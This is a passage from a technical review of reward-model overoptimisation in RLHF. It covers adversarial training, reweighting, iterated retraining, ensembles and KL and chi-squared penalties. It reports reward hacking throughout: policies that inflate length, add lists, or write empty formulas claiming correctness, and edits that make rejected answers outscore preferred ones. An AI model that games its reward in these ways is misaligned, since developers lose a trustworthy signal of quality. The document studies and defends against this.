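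The regularised reward models agreed best with the gold model on both familiar and unfamiliar data. Two other losses support part of the explanation. A loss that deliberately widened the gaps between scores did worse than ordinary training, as did one that divided each gap by the size of the scores so that their magnitude no longer counted. Magnitude therefore seems to carry useful information that should not be removed altogether.

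On the benchmark RM-Bench, the added term barely changed the overall accuracy of an 8-billion-parameter reward model, which was 70.1% without the term and 70.0% at its strongest setting. But accuracy on the hard pairs, where the differences are subtle, rose from 47.8% to 55.7%, while accuracy on the easy pairs fell from 88.4% to 81.9%.

The policies differed more. Hong and colleagues trained a policy with 1.5 billion parameters using RLOO, an algorithm that compares each completion with the average of the others for the same prompt. The gold score stalled in the second half of training with the ordinary reward model but kept rising with the regularised one. With 8-billion-parameter reward models, the regularised version made answers 40% shorter and raised the win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test judged by a language model, by 7%. Overall RM-Bench accuracy would not have shown a developer that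 the regularised reward model was better.

*InfoRM* (Miao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), an earlier method, also worked on the internal representation. It gave the reward model an information bottleneck, a compressed layer trained to keep what predicts the preference label and discard everything else about the response. The layer can discard a stylistic feature only if that feature does not help predict the labels, so if labellers consistently choose longer answers, the layer will keep information about length.

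### Training against attacks

Training a policy is in effect a search for responses that the reward model overrates. Adversarial training runs a similar search beforehand and trains the reward model not to overrate the responses it finds. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin, 2026) studies this method for both reward models and models that rank search results, since both score text.

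For three types of attack, they damage a training response y to make an altered version y′, and add the penalty

w · max( 0, r(x, y′) − r(x, y) )²,

where w sets the strength. The penalty is zero as long as the damaged version scores no higher than the original. The damage consists of random changes to characters and words, replacements of words chosen to raise the score, or the insertion of an unrelated sentence. A fourth type of attack makes small changes to the numbers that represent each word inside the network, in the direction that most increases the ordinary loss, and trains the reward model to rank the pair correctly anyway. The combined method uses all four.

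To test the result, the researchers edited rejected responses to 100 prompts, each for up to 512 steps, until they outscored the preferred responses. The reward models had 3 billion parameters.

| Attack | Success against ordinary model | Success against combined training |
|---|---|---|
| Random character and word changes | 93.3% | 62.7% |
| Replacements chosen to raise the score | 95.3% | 64.7% |
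| Natural-looking word substitutions | 99.3% | 97.0% |

Combined training did not include natural-looking substitutions, which still succeeded almost every time but needed 83 steps on average instead of 49. Inserting an unrelated sentence into a preferred response raised its score in 2.3% of cases with the ordinary reward model and in 0.03% after combined training. Training on the small internal changes alone gave little protection against inserted sentences. So adversarial training protects mainly against the attacks its designers anticipated, and an optimising policy can still find others.

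Average accuracy on two preference benchmarks fell slightly, from 63.3% to 62.9%. Tamber and colleagues then used 8-billion-parameter reward models to train policies of the same size, with two strengths of KL penalty. Gemini 3 Flash compared the policies' answers to 1,774 prompts. Policies trained with the combined reward models beat those trained with the ordinary one by small but statistically significant margins. With β = 0.01 and medium-strength adversarial training, for example, the combined version won 46.3% of comparisons and the ordinary version won 42.6%.

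The policies trained with the combined reward models also stayed closer to the reference policy. Less drift alone probably does not explain their better answers. Doubling the KL penalty also limits drift, but with the ordinary reward model it reduced the policy's average advantage over the untrained model from 0.29 to 0.21 on the judge's scale. The policies from the combined reward models scored between 0.32 and 0.34 under either penalty. The judge is a language model, however, and the experiment has no separate gold score to show whether a policy improves and then collapses.

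The researchers also compared medium and high strengths of adversarial training. The medium-strength reward model had lower loss on held-out comparisons and higher benchmark accuracy than the high-strength one, whose loss was higher than even the ordinary reward model's. Yet both led to better policies than the ordinary reward model did. The judge's preference scores for the medium-strength and high-strength policies did not differ significantly, though a small difference could have gone undetected. Ranking the three reward models by loss would therefore have wrongly placed the high-strength model last.

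Tamber and colleagues describe an earlier method, Adv-RM, that anticipates more flaws by training a second policy to write poor responses with high scores. These responses are then added to the reward model's training data. This method covers more flaws than a fixed list of edits, but still only those the second policy finds.

### Reweighting old comparisons as the policy moves

The changes described so far produce a reward model that stays fixed while the policy trains, so it no longer matches θ*, the best fit on the current policy's completions. The off-policy correction of Ackermann and colleagues repeatedly retrains the reward model on the original comparisons, each time giving more weight to those whose completions the current policy is more likely to produce.

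The weights follow from a short calculation. Let π₁ be the fine-tuned model that wrote the original responses, and πᵢ the current policy. If the current policy wrote the responses, a comparison in which y⁺ beats y⁻ would arise with probability

P(x) · πᵢ(y⁺|x) · πᵢ(y⁻|x) · P(y⁺ preferred to y⁻ | x).

In the original data, the same comparison arises with this probability but with π₁ in place of πᵢ. Dividing the first probability by the second gives the weight. The prompt's probability cancels, and so does the labeller's choice, since neither depends on which model wrote the responses:

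weight = πᵢ(y⁺|x) · πᵢ(y⁻|x) / ( π₁(y⁺|x) · π₁(y⁻|x) ).

Multiplying the loss of each old comparison by its weight gives, on average, the loss the reward model would have on comparisons from the current policy, so with enough data, the retrained reward model approaches θ*. The correction needs no new labels or completions for the reward model, but it does need the probability that the original model gave to every response. A developer may not have these probabilities for public datasets whose responses come from many models.

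The weights become unstable when the policy has moved far. Suppose that each token (a word or part of a word) has become 10% more likely in two responses of 100 tokens each. The weight for that pair is 1.1²⁰⁰, or about 190 million, and a few such pairs would outweigh the rest of the data. Ackermann and colleagues prove an upper limit on the extra loss from limited data that is proportional to the largest possible weight. If the largest weight grows tenfold, keeping the same guarantee requires roughly a hundred times as many comparisons.

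In their language-model experiments, they first cap the raw weights at 10 and then raise them to the power 0.001. The power alone would turn 190 million into 1.02, and with the cap, the final weight can never exceed about 1.002. Weights can fall further than they can rise. For example, a pair that has become e¹⁰⁰ times less likely gets a weight of about 0.9. The retrained reward model thus minimises something close to the original loss, with somewhat less weight on responses that the policy has become much less likely to produce. They use the unmodified weights only in a small two-dimensional demonstration, where the weights restored the reward model's accuracy around the current policy.

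Retraining after every update would take too much compute, so the researchers retrain after every 100,000 completions. At each retraining they also move the reference point of the KL penalty to the current policy, since the new reward model should be most accurate there. The table shows how often, in per cent, the gold model preferred the policy's responses to the reference responses. "Ordinary" means PPO with a fixed reward model, or GRPO for the largest policy.

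| Policy | Task | Ordinary | Two stages | Three stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 1 billion | Summaries | 62.9 | 71.4 | 73.6 |
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5 billion | Summaries | 80.5 | 87.7 | 89.6 |
| Pythia, 2.8 billion | Summaries | 47.3 | 63.4 | 75.4 |
| Pythia, 6.9 billion | Summaries | 64.9 | 78.6 | 79.8 |
| Pythia, 1 billion | Chat | 21.3 | 25.3 | 24.5 |
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5 billion | Chat | 66.1 | 68.5 | 69.5 |

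The first row averages three runs, and the others come from one run each. The gains are large for summaries and modest for chat. When GPT-4.1 Nano replaced the gold model as both labeller and judge, the win rate still rose, from 57.0% to 70.4%. The two extra rounds of reward-model training made a run about a fifth longer. Ono and colleagues later combined the method with SignCert-PO.

It is less clear how much of the improvement comes from the weights. In a separate set of single runs, ordinary PPO reached a win rate of 59.6%. Moving the reference point of the KL penalty while keeping the old reward model raised this to 67.5%. The full method reached 68.6% with two stages and 71.7% with three. Most of the gain over ordinary PPO therefore came from moving the reference point, which leaves the reward model untouched. Weakening the KL penalty alone did not produce the same gain.

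The remaining few points could come from the weights or from training a fresh reward model, whose random errors the policy has not yet learned to exploit. Ackermann and colleagues do not report a run that retrained the reward model with equal weights, which would separate the two effects. It would be especially informative because the flattened weights are already so close to equal. Across the four strengths of flattening they tried, win rates ranged from 70.0% to 74.4% with no clear trend, compared with 64.4% for ordinary PPO.

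### Collecting new comparisons in rounds

A developer who can afford new labels does not need the weights. In iterated RLHF, the current policy writes new responses, labellers compare them, and the developer trains a new reward model before optimising the policy again. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) studied four such rounds with a gold model as the labeller. The policy had 410 million parameters, the reward models had 70 million or 160 million, and each round added comparisons for 1,000 instructions. Most of the results are averages over eight runs.

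Repeated retraining reduced overoptimisation. After one round, the gold score fell below zero once the KL divergence passed about 200. After four rounds that restarted from the fine-tuned model, it stayed positive even at high divergence. The gap between the proxy and gold scores narrowed with every round, but most of the improvement came in the first three, and some overoptimisation remained after the fourth with every method the researchers tried.

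They compared three ways of using the growing stock of comparisons: training only on the newest, training on a fixed-size sample from all rounds, and training on everything. Training on everything worked best, even though the newest comparisons match the current policy most closely. This is probably because a single round fell short of the threshold of about 2,000 comparisons that Gao and colleagues had found. With larger rounds, training only on the newest comparisons might work better.

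The policy's starting point in each round also mattered. Restarting from the fine-tuned model was the most reliable choice, although it discards the previous round's progress. Continuing from the latest policy was the worst. Once that policy had heavily exploited one reward model, a better reward model did not repair it, and its average gold score did not rise above zero in the third and fourth rounds. Starting from a blend of the previous round's initial and final parameters gave steady improvement but could not repair the worst runs.

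Ackermann and colleagues also carried their policies over from one stage to the next, but these policies kept improving. This may be because the policies had moved less before each retraining of the reward model. Ackermann and colleagues used a KL penalty of 0.05 or more, compared with 0.0001 for Wolf and colleagues, so their policies had probably done less damage by then. If so, a developer who wants to keep the policy's progress has to retrain the reward model before the true reward collapses, and that moment is hard to recognise without a gold model.

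## Using several reward models

Unlike retraining, which replaces the reward model after the policy has begun to exploit it, an ensemble scores every response with several reward models from the start and combines the scores. Reward models trained separately should make partly different mistakes, so a response that one overrates should get ordinary scores from the others. The ensemble gives less protection when the models share more of their mistakes.

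### Building an ensemble

Most ensembles come from fine-tuning one pretrained model several times on the same comparisons, changing only the random seed, which sets the reward head's starting weights and the order of the training data. A developer can also repeat the pretraining with a new seed for each member, but this takes far more computation. To use fewer resources, a developer can freeze the pretrained model and train a LoRA adapter, a small correction to the frozen weights, for each member. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, which has 16.8 million weights, an adapter made of a 4,096 by 8 matrix and an 8 by 4,096 matrix has about 65,000.

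With m reward models and scores r₁ to r_m, the common ways to combine them are:

- **Mean:** (r₁ + … + r_m) / m.
- **Worst case:** the lowest of the m scores.
- **Mean minus a penalty:** mean − λ · variance, where the variance measures how widely the scores spread around their mean and λ sets the strength. Some versions subtract the standard deviation instead.

The models' scores need a common zero point before they can be combined, because the Bradley-Terry loss determines only the differences between one model's scores for the same prompt. If one model's scores for a prompt are all 3 points higher, its score will almost never be the lowest, so it will rarely affect the result under the worst-case rule. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) therefore adds a small term to the training loss that pulls the two scores in each pair towards a sum of zero.

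The table gives an invented example with five reward models and λ = 0.5. One reward model overrates response B, and all five overrate response C.

| Response | True quality | Five scores | Mean | Worst case | Mean minus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 1.0, 1.2, 0.9, 1.1, 0.8 | 1.00 | 0.8 | 0.99 |
| B | 0.5 | 4.0, 0.5, 0.7, 0.4, 0.6 | 1.24 | 0.4 | 0.28 |
| C | 0.5 | 2.1, 2.0, 1.9, 2.2, 1.8 | 2.00 | 1.8 | 1.99 |

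The first reward model alone puts B 3 points above A. Taking the mean cuts B's lead to 0.24, while the worst case and the penalised mean both put A first. None of the rules helps with C, because its scores are as close together as A's, so its penalty is just as small. Under the two conservative rules, an unusually good response loses most of its score if a single reward model underrates it.

### Ensembles against a gold model

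Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, repeated the gold-model experiment with ensembles of five proxy reward models. Their gold model had 7 billion parameters and labelled pairs of responses to 46,000 instructions. The proxies had between 7 million and 1.3 billion parameters, and the policy had 1.4 billion. Each ensemble's members differed only in fine-tuning seed. In some runs the researchers flipped a quarter of the labels at random to imitate disagreement among human labellers.

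The first tests used best-of-n sampling with n up to 12,500, a KL divergence of about 8.4. The gold score never started to fall under the worst-case rule or the variance penalty, but it did under the plain mean when the labels were noisy. Ensembles raised the final gold score over the average single reward model by up to about 30% with clean labels and up to about 75% with noisy ones.

Overoptimisation was harder to prevent with PPO. Without a KL penalty, the two conservative rules reduced it but did not eliminate it. Adding a penalty of β = 0.01 was enough to prevent the rest, with no notable loss of gold score. With a single reward model, preventing overoptimisation took a penalty of β = 0.2, twenty times as large, which lowered the final gold score.

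The conservative rules seem to have done better because the mean let the policy drift towards responses that some members overrated. With noisy labels, the variance of the members' scores on the policy's completions grew about 2.5-fold when the policy trained on the mean, but only by about 20% when it trained with the variance penalty. Four members worked noticeably better than three, and a fifth added little. The benefit persisted with larger reward models and more data.

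However, random label flips are an easy test for an ensemble because, unlike a shared preference for long answers among labellers, they do not lead every member to learn the same wrong rule.

### Separate pretraining, and the hacks that survived

Eisenstein and colleagues studied three tasks. They used human preferences for summaries of Reddit posts and helpful answers in a dialogue, and they scored news summaries for factual consistency with the article. They pretrained Google's T5 language model from scratch five times at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters, and fine-tuned each model five times for each task. This gave 25 reward models per task and size, from which they could build ensembles whose members differed in pretraining or only in fine-tuning.

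The 25 models were almost equally accurate on held-out comparisons. At the largest size, they averaged 71.4% on Reddit summaries, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But when one model was used to select responses, models with the same pretraining tended to overrate its choices too, while those with different pretraining scored them much lower. Two reward models with different pretraining picked different responses as the best of 16 candidates more than half the time.

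This is why separate pretraining helped more. Fine-tuning starts from the features that the pretrained network already has, so several fine-tuning runs inherit the same blind spots. In best-of-n sampling on Reddit summaries, with the largest reward models and the mean rule, the win rate over the fine-tuned policy was:

| Reward model | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Average single model | 85.3% |
| Ensemble with separate fine-tuning | 87.3% |
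| Ensemble with separate pretraining | 90.0% |

The judge in this comparison was a larger T5 reward model. During reinforcement learning, its score often fell while the proxy score rose. This happened most often with single reward models. It also happened in many runs with fine-tuning ensembles, but with separately pretrained ensembles it happened only at the smallest size. More reward hacking was found when the judge was Google's PaLM 2, which had not been trained on the preference data. The T5 judge was trained on the same comparisons as the reward models, so it probably shared some of their errors.

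The choice of rule mattered less than in the experiments of Coste and colleagues. The mean was usually at or near the top, and the worst-case rule generally did worse. One likely reason is that random label flips produce errors specific to each member, which a conservative rule can catch, whereas human preferences produce more errors that all members share.

Eisenstein and colleagues then looked for such shared errors in policies trained with the pretraining ensemble, and found several:

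- **Helpful answers:** about half came to contain a list. In the training data, the share was about 8% among both preferred and rejected answers.
- **Reddit summaries:** they doubled in length, and so did the longest stretch of text they had in common with the post.
- **News summaries:** they became shorter and left out numbers, which gave them fewer chances to contradict the article.

Labellers had slightly preferred longer summaries, and every reward model extended that preference far beyond the lengths in the data. The lists are harder to explain, since the labels showed no preference for them. Eisenstein and colleagues point to a known weakness of ensembles. Disagreement among the members is a fair measure of uncertainty when the choice between two completions is close, but it can be too low on inputs far from the training data. Policy optimisation moves the completions towards such inputs,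 where all the members can make the same mistake.

### How far averaging can go

A short formula shows how much a shared error limits an ensemble. Suppose each member's error has variance σ², and any two members' errors have correlation ρ. The variance of the error in the mean score is then

σ² · ( 1/m + ρ · (m − 1)/m ).

If each reward model's error has variance σ², averaging five models with independent errors reduces the variance to 0.2σ². If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, averaging five reduces it only to 0.6σ², and no number of models can reduce it below 0.5σ². *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) derives a similar limit on the accuracy of combined evaluators. If each evaluator is right 84% of the time and their errors have a correlation of 0.5, no number of them can exceed 92% accuracy.

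Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, estimated that four real evaluators were worth about 1.5 independent ones. That may be too low, because they measured errors against another learned judge, and that judge's own mistakes look like an error shared by all four. They also prove that a shared error can't be detected from the evaluators' scores alone. In the example above, the scores for response C fit a true quality of 2.0 with tiny errors just as well as a true quality of 0.5 with a shared error of 1.5.

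One experiment compared ways of combining five evaluators on 120 school mathematics problems, with 32 candidate answers to each. No way of combining them selected correct answers detectably more often than the plain mean. The five together selected a correct answer 2.8 percentage points more often than single evaluators did on average. The experiment could not show large differences, because the small language model that wrote the candidates was right only 3% of the time.

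Monteiro Paes and colleagues extend the argument to the trained policy. Let r̄ be the average score over all the reward models that a training procedure could produce with different seeds. As m grows, the true reward of a policy trained on the mean of m such models approaches that of a policy trained on r̄. The bound on the expected gap shrinks as 1/√m, so halving the bound takes four times as many reward models. The policy approaches the best result possible under the KL penalty only if r̄ equals the true reward.

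The theorem has four conditions:

- The reward models are independent draws from the same distribution.
- All scores, including the true reward, are bounded.
- The ensemble uses the plain mean, so the result does not cover the worst case or a variance penalty.
- The policy exactly maximises the KL-penalised objective. In the researchers' own experiments, PPO and GRPO fell well short of this.

The rate also omits a constant that can be very large. If no score exceeds 1 in absolute value, the constant is at most e^(2/β)/β. This bound is 7.4 for β = 1 but about 11,900 for β = 0.25. The theorem therefore describes what an ensemble converges to as it grows, but guarantees little about five reward models under a weak KL penalty.

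This helps explain why T5 ensembles do better when their members are pretrained separately. If all members start from one pretrained model, r̄ averages only over fine-tuning runs and keeps every error that comes from that model. With separate pretraining, r̄ also averages over pretraining runs, so errors peculiar to one of them shrink. Errors from the preference data remain in both cases.

### A panel of language models

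The members of an ensemble can differ more than this if they come from different developers. Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, tested such an ensemble without a trained reward model. Their policy, Qwen3-4B-Base, solved school mathematics problems. They then gave an evaluator language model each solution with the question "Is the answer correct?" and used the logarithm of the probability it assigned to "Yes" as the reward.

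When the policy acted as its own evaluator, accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%. When training continued far past that point, the reward kept rising while accuracy collapsed. The policy was by then writing solutions that were just formulas for claiming to be correct or repeating the final answer.

Rentschler and Roberts then averaged the log-probabilities from four evaluators: the policy itself and fixed models from the Llama, SmolLM and Mistral families. The reward became smoother, but accuracy still collapsed late in training. The policy had learned empty patterns of reasoning that most of the evaluators scored highly.

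Averaging logarithms gives a dissenting evaluator considerable weight. If three evaluators put the probability of "Yes" at 99% and the fourth puts it at 1%, the reward is the same as from a single evaluator at 31%. A single exploitable evaluator is therefore unlikely to explain the late collapse. However, one of the four evaluators was the policy itself, which changed during training, so the experiment did not test four fixed evaluators. It also did not include a worst-case rule.

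Giving the evaluator some correct answers helped more than adding evaluators. When its prompt included the correct answer for 1% of the training problems, the collapse largely disappeared and accuracy fell only slightly. With 10%, accuracy remained stable.

### Cheaper versions

An ensemble multiplies the compute needed for both training and scoring. Fu and Xue (2026), in *UMM-RM*, found that four reward models of 1.1 billion parameters took about 1,540 milliseconds to score a batch of 32 responses, compared with 380 for one. Lighter versions reduce training, memory use or scoring time, but their members have more in common.

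| Version | What the developer trains | Scoring cost per completion | What the members share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate pretraining | m full models, from scratch | m models | Preference data and architecture |
| Separate fine-tuning | m full models | m models | Also the pretrained model |
| LoRA adapters | m small adapters | m passes through the adapted model | Also the frozen weights |
| Several reward heads | One network with m heads | One model | All features |
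| Weight averaging | m full models | One model | The pretrained model |
| Merged experts | One enlarged network | One model | Starting weights and training run |

LoRA adapters mainly save memory. As *Mitigating Reward Overoptimization via Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* points out, the developer still has to train every adapter and query each one for every completion. Some versions add a diversity penalty during training to make the adapters differ more from one another.

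Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation*, put three reward heads on one network and took the lowest of the three scores. With a policy of 1.3 billion parameters, this reached a gold score similar to that of three full reward models. But if the shared features don't distinguish a good response from a bad one, no head can. According to Fu and Xue, an earlier comparison found LoRA ensembles more effective against reward hacking than ensembles of heads.

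Weight averaging trains several full reward models but runs only one. In *WARM*, Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues (2024) fine-tune reward models from the same pretrained model and average their weights into a single network. This works because models with the same pretraining stay close enough that the average of two is still a good reward model. It does not work for models trained from scratch, so it rules out the separate pretraining that helped most in the T5 experiments. Ramé and colleagues instead vary the data order, the learning rate and the fine-tuning checkpoint each model starts from.

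In a simplified analysis, averaging the reward models' weights has a different effect from averaging their scores. A feature that a share p of the training runs learn to use is scaled by p in the mean score, but by p² after weight averaging. A quirk from one run in five is therefore scaled by 0.04 instead of 0.2, while a feature that every run learns is scaled by 1 under both methods. Weight averaging thus suppresses the quirks of single runs more strongly, but does not reduce an error that all runs share. It also produces only one score, so a developer can no longer measure disagreement between the models or apply a conservative rule.

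On Reddit summaries, a policy trained with WARM won 79.4% of comparisons against one trained with a single reward model. The language model that judged the comparisons had also labelled the training pairs, so the win rate would not reveal any bias in that model. WARM also did better than an ordinary ensemble, though the ensemble was limited to two members to save compute. WARM delayed reward hacking but did not prevent it. Averaging ten reward models instead of six delayed it further but did not improve peak performance, perhaps because the four added models were less accurate.

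Fu and Xue's own method, UMM-RM, gets its variety from a single training run. They turn the fine-tuned model into a mixture of experts, a network that combines the outputs of several parallel versions of a layer. Each of the eight experts starts as a copy of the original layer. One is always active and contributes 75% of the output, and a router chooses two, four or six of the other seven for each token. After training the model on preferences, they average the experts' weights to recover a network of the original size, using proportions for the seven routed experts that they fit on 1,000 comparisons.

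Training took about two hours, compared with one for an ordinary reward model and four for an ensemble of four. The merged model scored responses as fast as the ordinary one. In PPO runs, the policy trained with the merged model reached a higher peak gold score than the one trained with the ordinary model and ended well above it, but its score still declined after the peak. GPT-4.1 nano compared the merged model's policy with one trained on the mean of four reward models. The version with six routed experts won 22.0% of comparisons and lost 17.6%, while the version with four won 11.8% and lost 17.1%. The rest were ties.

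The margins are small, and the baseline was weak. In separate tests on Anthropic's comparisons of helpful answers, the ordinary reward model ranked only 44.6% of pairs correctly, worse than guessing, while UMM-RM ranked 57.6% correctly. The gain was much smaller with reward models built on Qwen2.5-0.5B, where the ordinary one ranked 65.8% of the same pairs correctly and the best version of UMM-RM ranked 67.2%.

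## Restraining the policy's updates: KL penalties, reference resets and gradient regularisation

A developer who has one finished reward model, and no data or budget to train another, can still control how the policy changes, usually with a KL penalty. More recent methods move the reference policy during training, or discourage the policy from settling where the reward changes sharply.

### The best policy under a KL penalty

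Written out in full, the policy that exactly maximises the KL-penalised objective is

π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp( r(x, y) / β ) / Z(x),

where r is the proxy reward and Z(x) is the average of exp(r/β) over the reference policy's completions. Dividing by Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to one. Training therefore multiplies the probability of each response by a weight, w = exp(r/β) / Z. Monteiro Paes and colleagues use this weight to calculate what happens to the true reward, r*:

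gain in average true reward = Cov( r*, w ),

where the covariance is over completions from the reference policy. The derivation is short. The average of r* under the trained policy equals the average of w · r* under the reference policy, and w itself averages one. Subtracting the starting average of r* leaves the covariance.

When β is large, w is close to 1 + (r − average r)/β, so the gain is roughly Cov(r*, r)/β. Light optimisation therefore helps whenever the proxy and the true reward are positively correlated among the reference policy's completions. As β falls, the exponential gives more weight to the few completions with the highest proxy reward, and the result depends on whether their true reward is also high.

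An invented example shows the turn. A prompt has three possible responses:

- **Good:** reference probability 0.49, true reward 1, proxy reward 1.
- **Bland:** reference probability 0.50, true reward 0, proxy reward 0.
- **Exploit:** reference probability 0.01, true reward −2, proxy reward 3.

The proxy reward equals the true reward on 99% of the reference policy's completions, and the correlation between the two is 0.60. The table shows the best policy at four penalty strengths.

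| β | Good | Bland | Exploit | Mean proxy reward | Mean true reward | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 49% | 50% | 1% | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0 |
| 2 | 60% | 37% | 3% | 0.70 | 0.53 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 66% | 25% | 10% | 0.95 | 0.46 | 0.24 |
| 0.5 | 44% | 6% | 49% | 1.93 | −0.55 | 1.76 |
| 0.25 | 2% | 0% | 98% | 2.97 | −1.95 | 4.46 |

The mean proxy reward necessarily rises throughout. Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that the gain equals β times the sum of the two KL divergences between the trained and reference policies, one in each direction. That sum is never negative, so a rising proxy reward is not evidence that the proxy is sound.

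An error e in a response's proxy reward affects its probability through the factor exp(e/β). In the example, the proxy overrates the exploit by 5 points, which multiplies the exploit's odds against the bland response by exp(5/β), compared with a policy trained on the true reward. This factor is 12 at β = 2, 148 at β = 1, about 22,000 at β = 0.5 and about 485 million at β = 0.25, since each halving of β squares it. The loss in true reward can't keep growing at that rate, because no policy does worse than giving the worst response every time. Compared with the best policy for the true reward, the losses at these four values of β are 0.08, 0.27, 1.42 and 2.93.

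If the policy collapses to always giving one response that the reference policy gives 1% of the time, its KL divergence from the reference policy is only ln 100, or about 4.6.

With the covariance formula, a developer who has a trusted measure of quality can score completions from the reference policy and estimate the effect of a reward model, at any β, before training. Monteiro Paes and colleagues found that about 1,000 completions per prompt were usually enough, but that the estimates converged more slowly at small β. The example shows why, since a sample of 100 completions has a 37% chance of containing no exploits. At β = 0.25, a sample with no exploits would give an estimated mean true reward of about 0.98, when the correct figure is −1.95.

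### Errors with heavy tails

In the example, the penalty works if β is large enough. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) describes a case in which it fails at every value of β.

A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding a value x falls more slowly than any exponential as x grows. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the reference policy, a policy can have an arbitrarily high average proxy reward while its KL divergence from the reference policy is arbitrarily close to zero. The policy they construct behaves almost exactly like the reference policy but occasionally produces a response with an enormous proxy reward.

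Suppose the chance of a score above t is 1/t³. A policy that gives responses scoring above 1,000 one time in a hundred raises the average score by about 10 or more, at a KL divergence of about 0.15. A policy that gives responses scoring above a million one time in 100,000 raises the average by as much, at a divergence of about 0.0003. If the chance of a score above t were e^(−t) instead, the first policy would need a divergence of about 10. With a heavy tail, the divergence needed for the same gain falls towards zero as the scores become more extreme. The KL penalty, which is β times the divergence, also falls towards zero, so choosing a larger β doesn't help. In the exact solution, the normalising constant Z is infinite at every β.

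A policy with almost no divergence writes almost the same responses as before. If the true reward is not heavy-tailed, the proxy reward can grow without limit while the average true reward barely changes. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart.

The theorem shows that such policies exist, but training may not find them. Kwa and colleagues think ordinary training with a fixed β would more likely raise both the reward and the divergence. They are more worried about developers who adjust β to hold the divergence at a target. Once the reward is large, a policy with a fixed divergence gains more by making its rare exploits more extreme than by keeping its other responses good.

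They then looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and Starling 7B-alpha. Scores for 16,000 responses from a Llama chat model followed a roughly normal distribution, which has light tails. Scores for 30,000 sequences of random tokens were also roughly normal for the smaller model and ambiguous for Starling. Because sampling rarely produces extreme scores, they also searched for token sequences that Starling scores too highly. The best one they found was so improbable that a policy producing it 1% of the time would have a divergence of about 13, and the average score would rise by only about 0.02. A stronger search might find more harmful sequences, but there was no sign of the catastrophic case in these reward models.

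Light tails do not guarantee safety either. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the error and the true reward are light-tailed and independent, and the true reward has no upper limit, weakening the penalty raises the true reward without limit. The three-response example violates independence because the largest error falls on the worst response. Errors that average zero at every level of quality can violate it too. Suppose quality follows a standard normal distribution, and the proxy is exact except for mediocre responses, with quality between −1 and 1, where it has normal noise with a variance of 4. The highest scores then come almost entirely from mediocre responses with large positive noise, so selecting for them never yields an average quality much above 1. (The paper puts the limit at 0, but the calculation gives 1.) Kwa and colleagues suggest that this kind of dependence explains why Gao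 and colleagues saw the gold score fall even though reward models appear to be light-tailed.

### Chi-squared penalties

Because the KL divergence averages the logarithm of the ratio π/π_ref, a response that has become 100 times likelier counts for only 4.6. The chi-squared divergence averages the ratio itself and subtracts one, so the same response counts for 100. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, argue that this steeper charge is the right one, because it measures how far a reward model's accuracy carries over to a new policy. If the root-mean-square error on the reference policy's completions is ε, then

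average error on the new policy's completions ≤ ε · √(1 + χ²).

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a policy with a chi-squared divergence of 8 can encounter an average error of at most 3ε. A small KL divergence gives no comparable guarantee.

Huang and colleagues add a chi-squared penalty to the KL penalty. If rewards span a range R, the best policy can then raise a response's probability by a factor of at most about 1 + R/β, compared with up to e^(R/β) under the KL penalty alone. For R = 3 and β = 0.25, these limits are about 13 and 163,000.

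Replacing the KL penalty in the three-response example with β/2 times the chi-squared divergence gives a mean true reward of 0.56, 0.66, 0.82 and 0.70 at the same four values of β. Equal values of β don't mean equal restraint, so it is fairer to compare the best results at any β, which are 0.83 with chi-squared and 0.53 with KL. The difference arises because the weight is now 1 + (r − average r)/β, which is linear in the proxy reward as long as no response has reached zero probability. Over that range, the gain in mean true reward is exactly Cov(r*, r)/β, which is positive whenever the proxy and true rewards are positively correlated. At smaller β, some responses reach zero probability and the protection wears off, with the mean true reward falling to −0.24 at β = 0.05.

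Huang and colleagues give an example in which the error comes from missing data. The reference policy gives a safe answer, with a reward of 0.5, half the time. Two rare answers each have probability 1/(2n), where n is the number of comparisons in the data. One has a reward of 1, and the other, like all the remaining answers, has a reward of 0. There is a fair chance that neither rare answer appears in the data, and the reward model may then rate the zero-reward one highest. If it does, with n = 100 and β = 0.1, a KL-penalised policy gives that answer about 60% of the time, compared with about 3% when a chi-squared penalty is added. A much stronger KL penalty would also avoid the mistake, but it would keep the policy from choosing the safe answer more often.

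Their guarantee covers errors from having too few comparisons. It assumes the comparisons are between completions from the reference policy, and that some policy in the class being trained is the right one for the true reward. It does not cover a reward model that systematically scores one common kind of answer higher. In the earlier example with A and B answers, switching completely to A has a chi-squared divergence of only 1. Their main algorithm trains directly on preference pairs, but they prove similar guarantees for training against a separate reward model.

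Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, reach the same penalty without assuming that the errors come from limited data. They count as a proxy any reward that correlates with the true reward on the reference policy's behaviour, and as reward hacking any optimisation of it that leaves the true reward lower than at the start. With ρ for the correlation, and σ and σ* for the standard deviations of the proxy and true rewards under the reference policy, they prove that

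(gain in true reward) / σ* ≥ (1/ρ) · [ (gain in proxy reward) / σ − √( (1 − ρ²) · χ² ) ].

If the right-hand side is positive, the true reward has gone up. For the best chi-squared policy in the three-response example, the bound guarantees a gain of at least 0.20, and the actual gain is 0.36. For the KL policy at β = 0.25, the right-hand side is far below zero, so the bound correctly gives no guarantee. A developer can apply this test during training, but estimating ρ requires some judgements of the true quality of the reference policy's completions.

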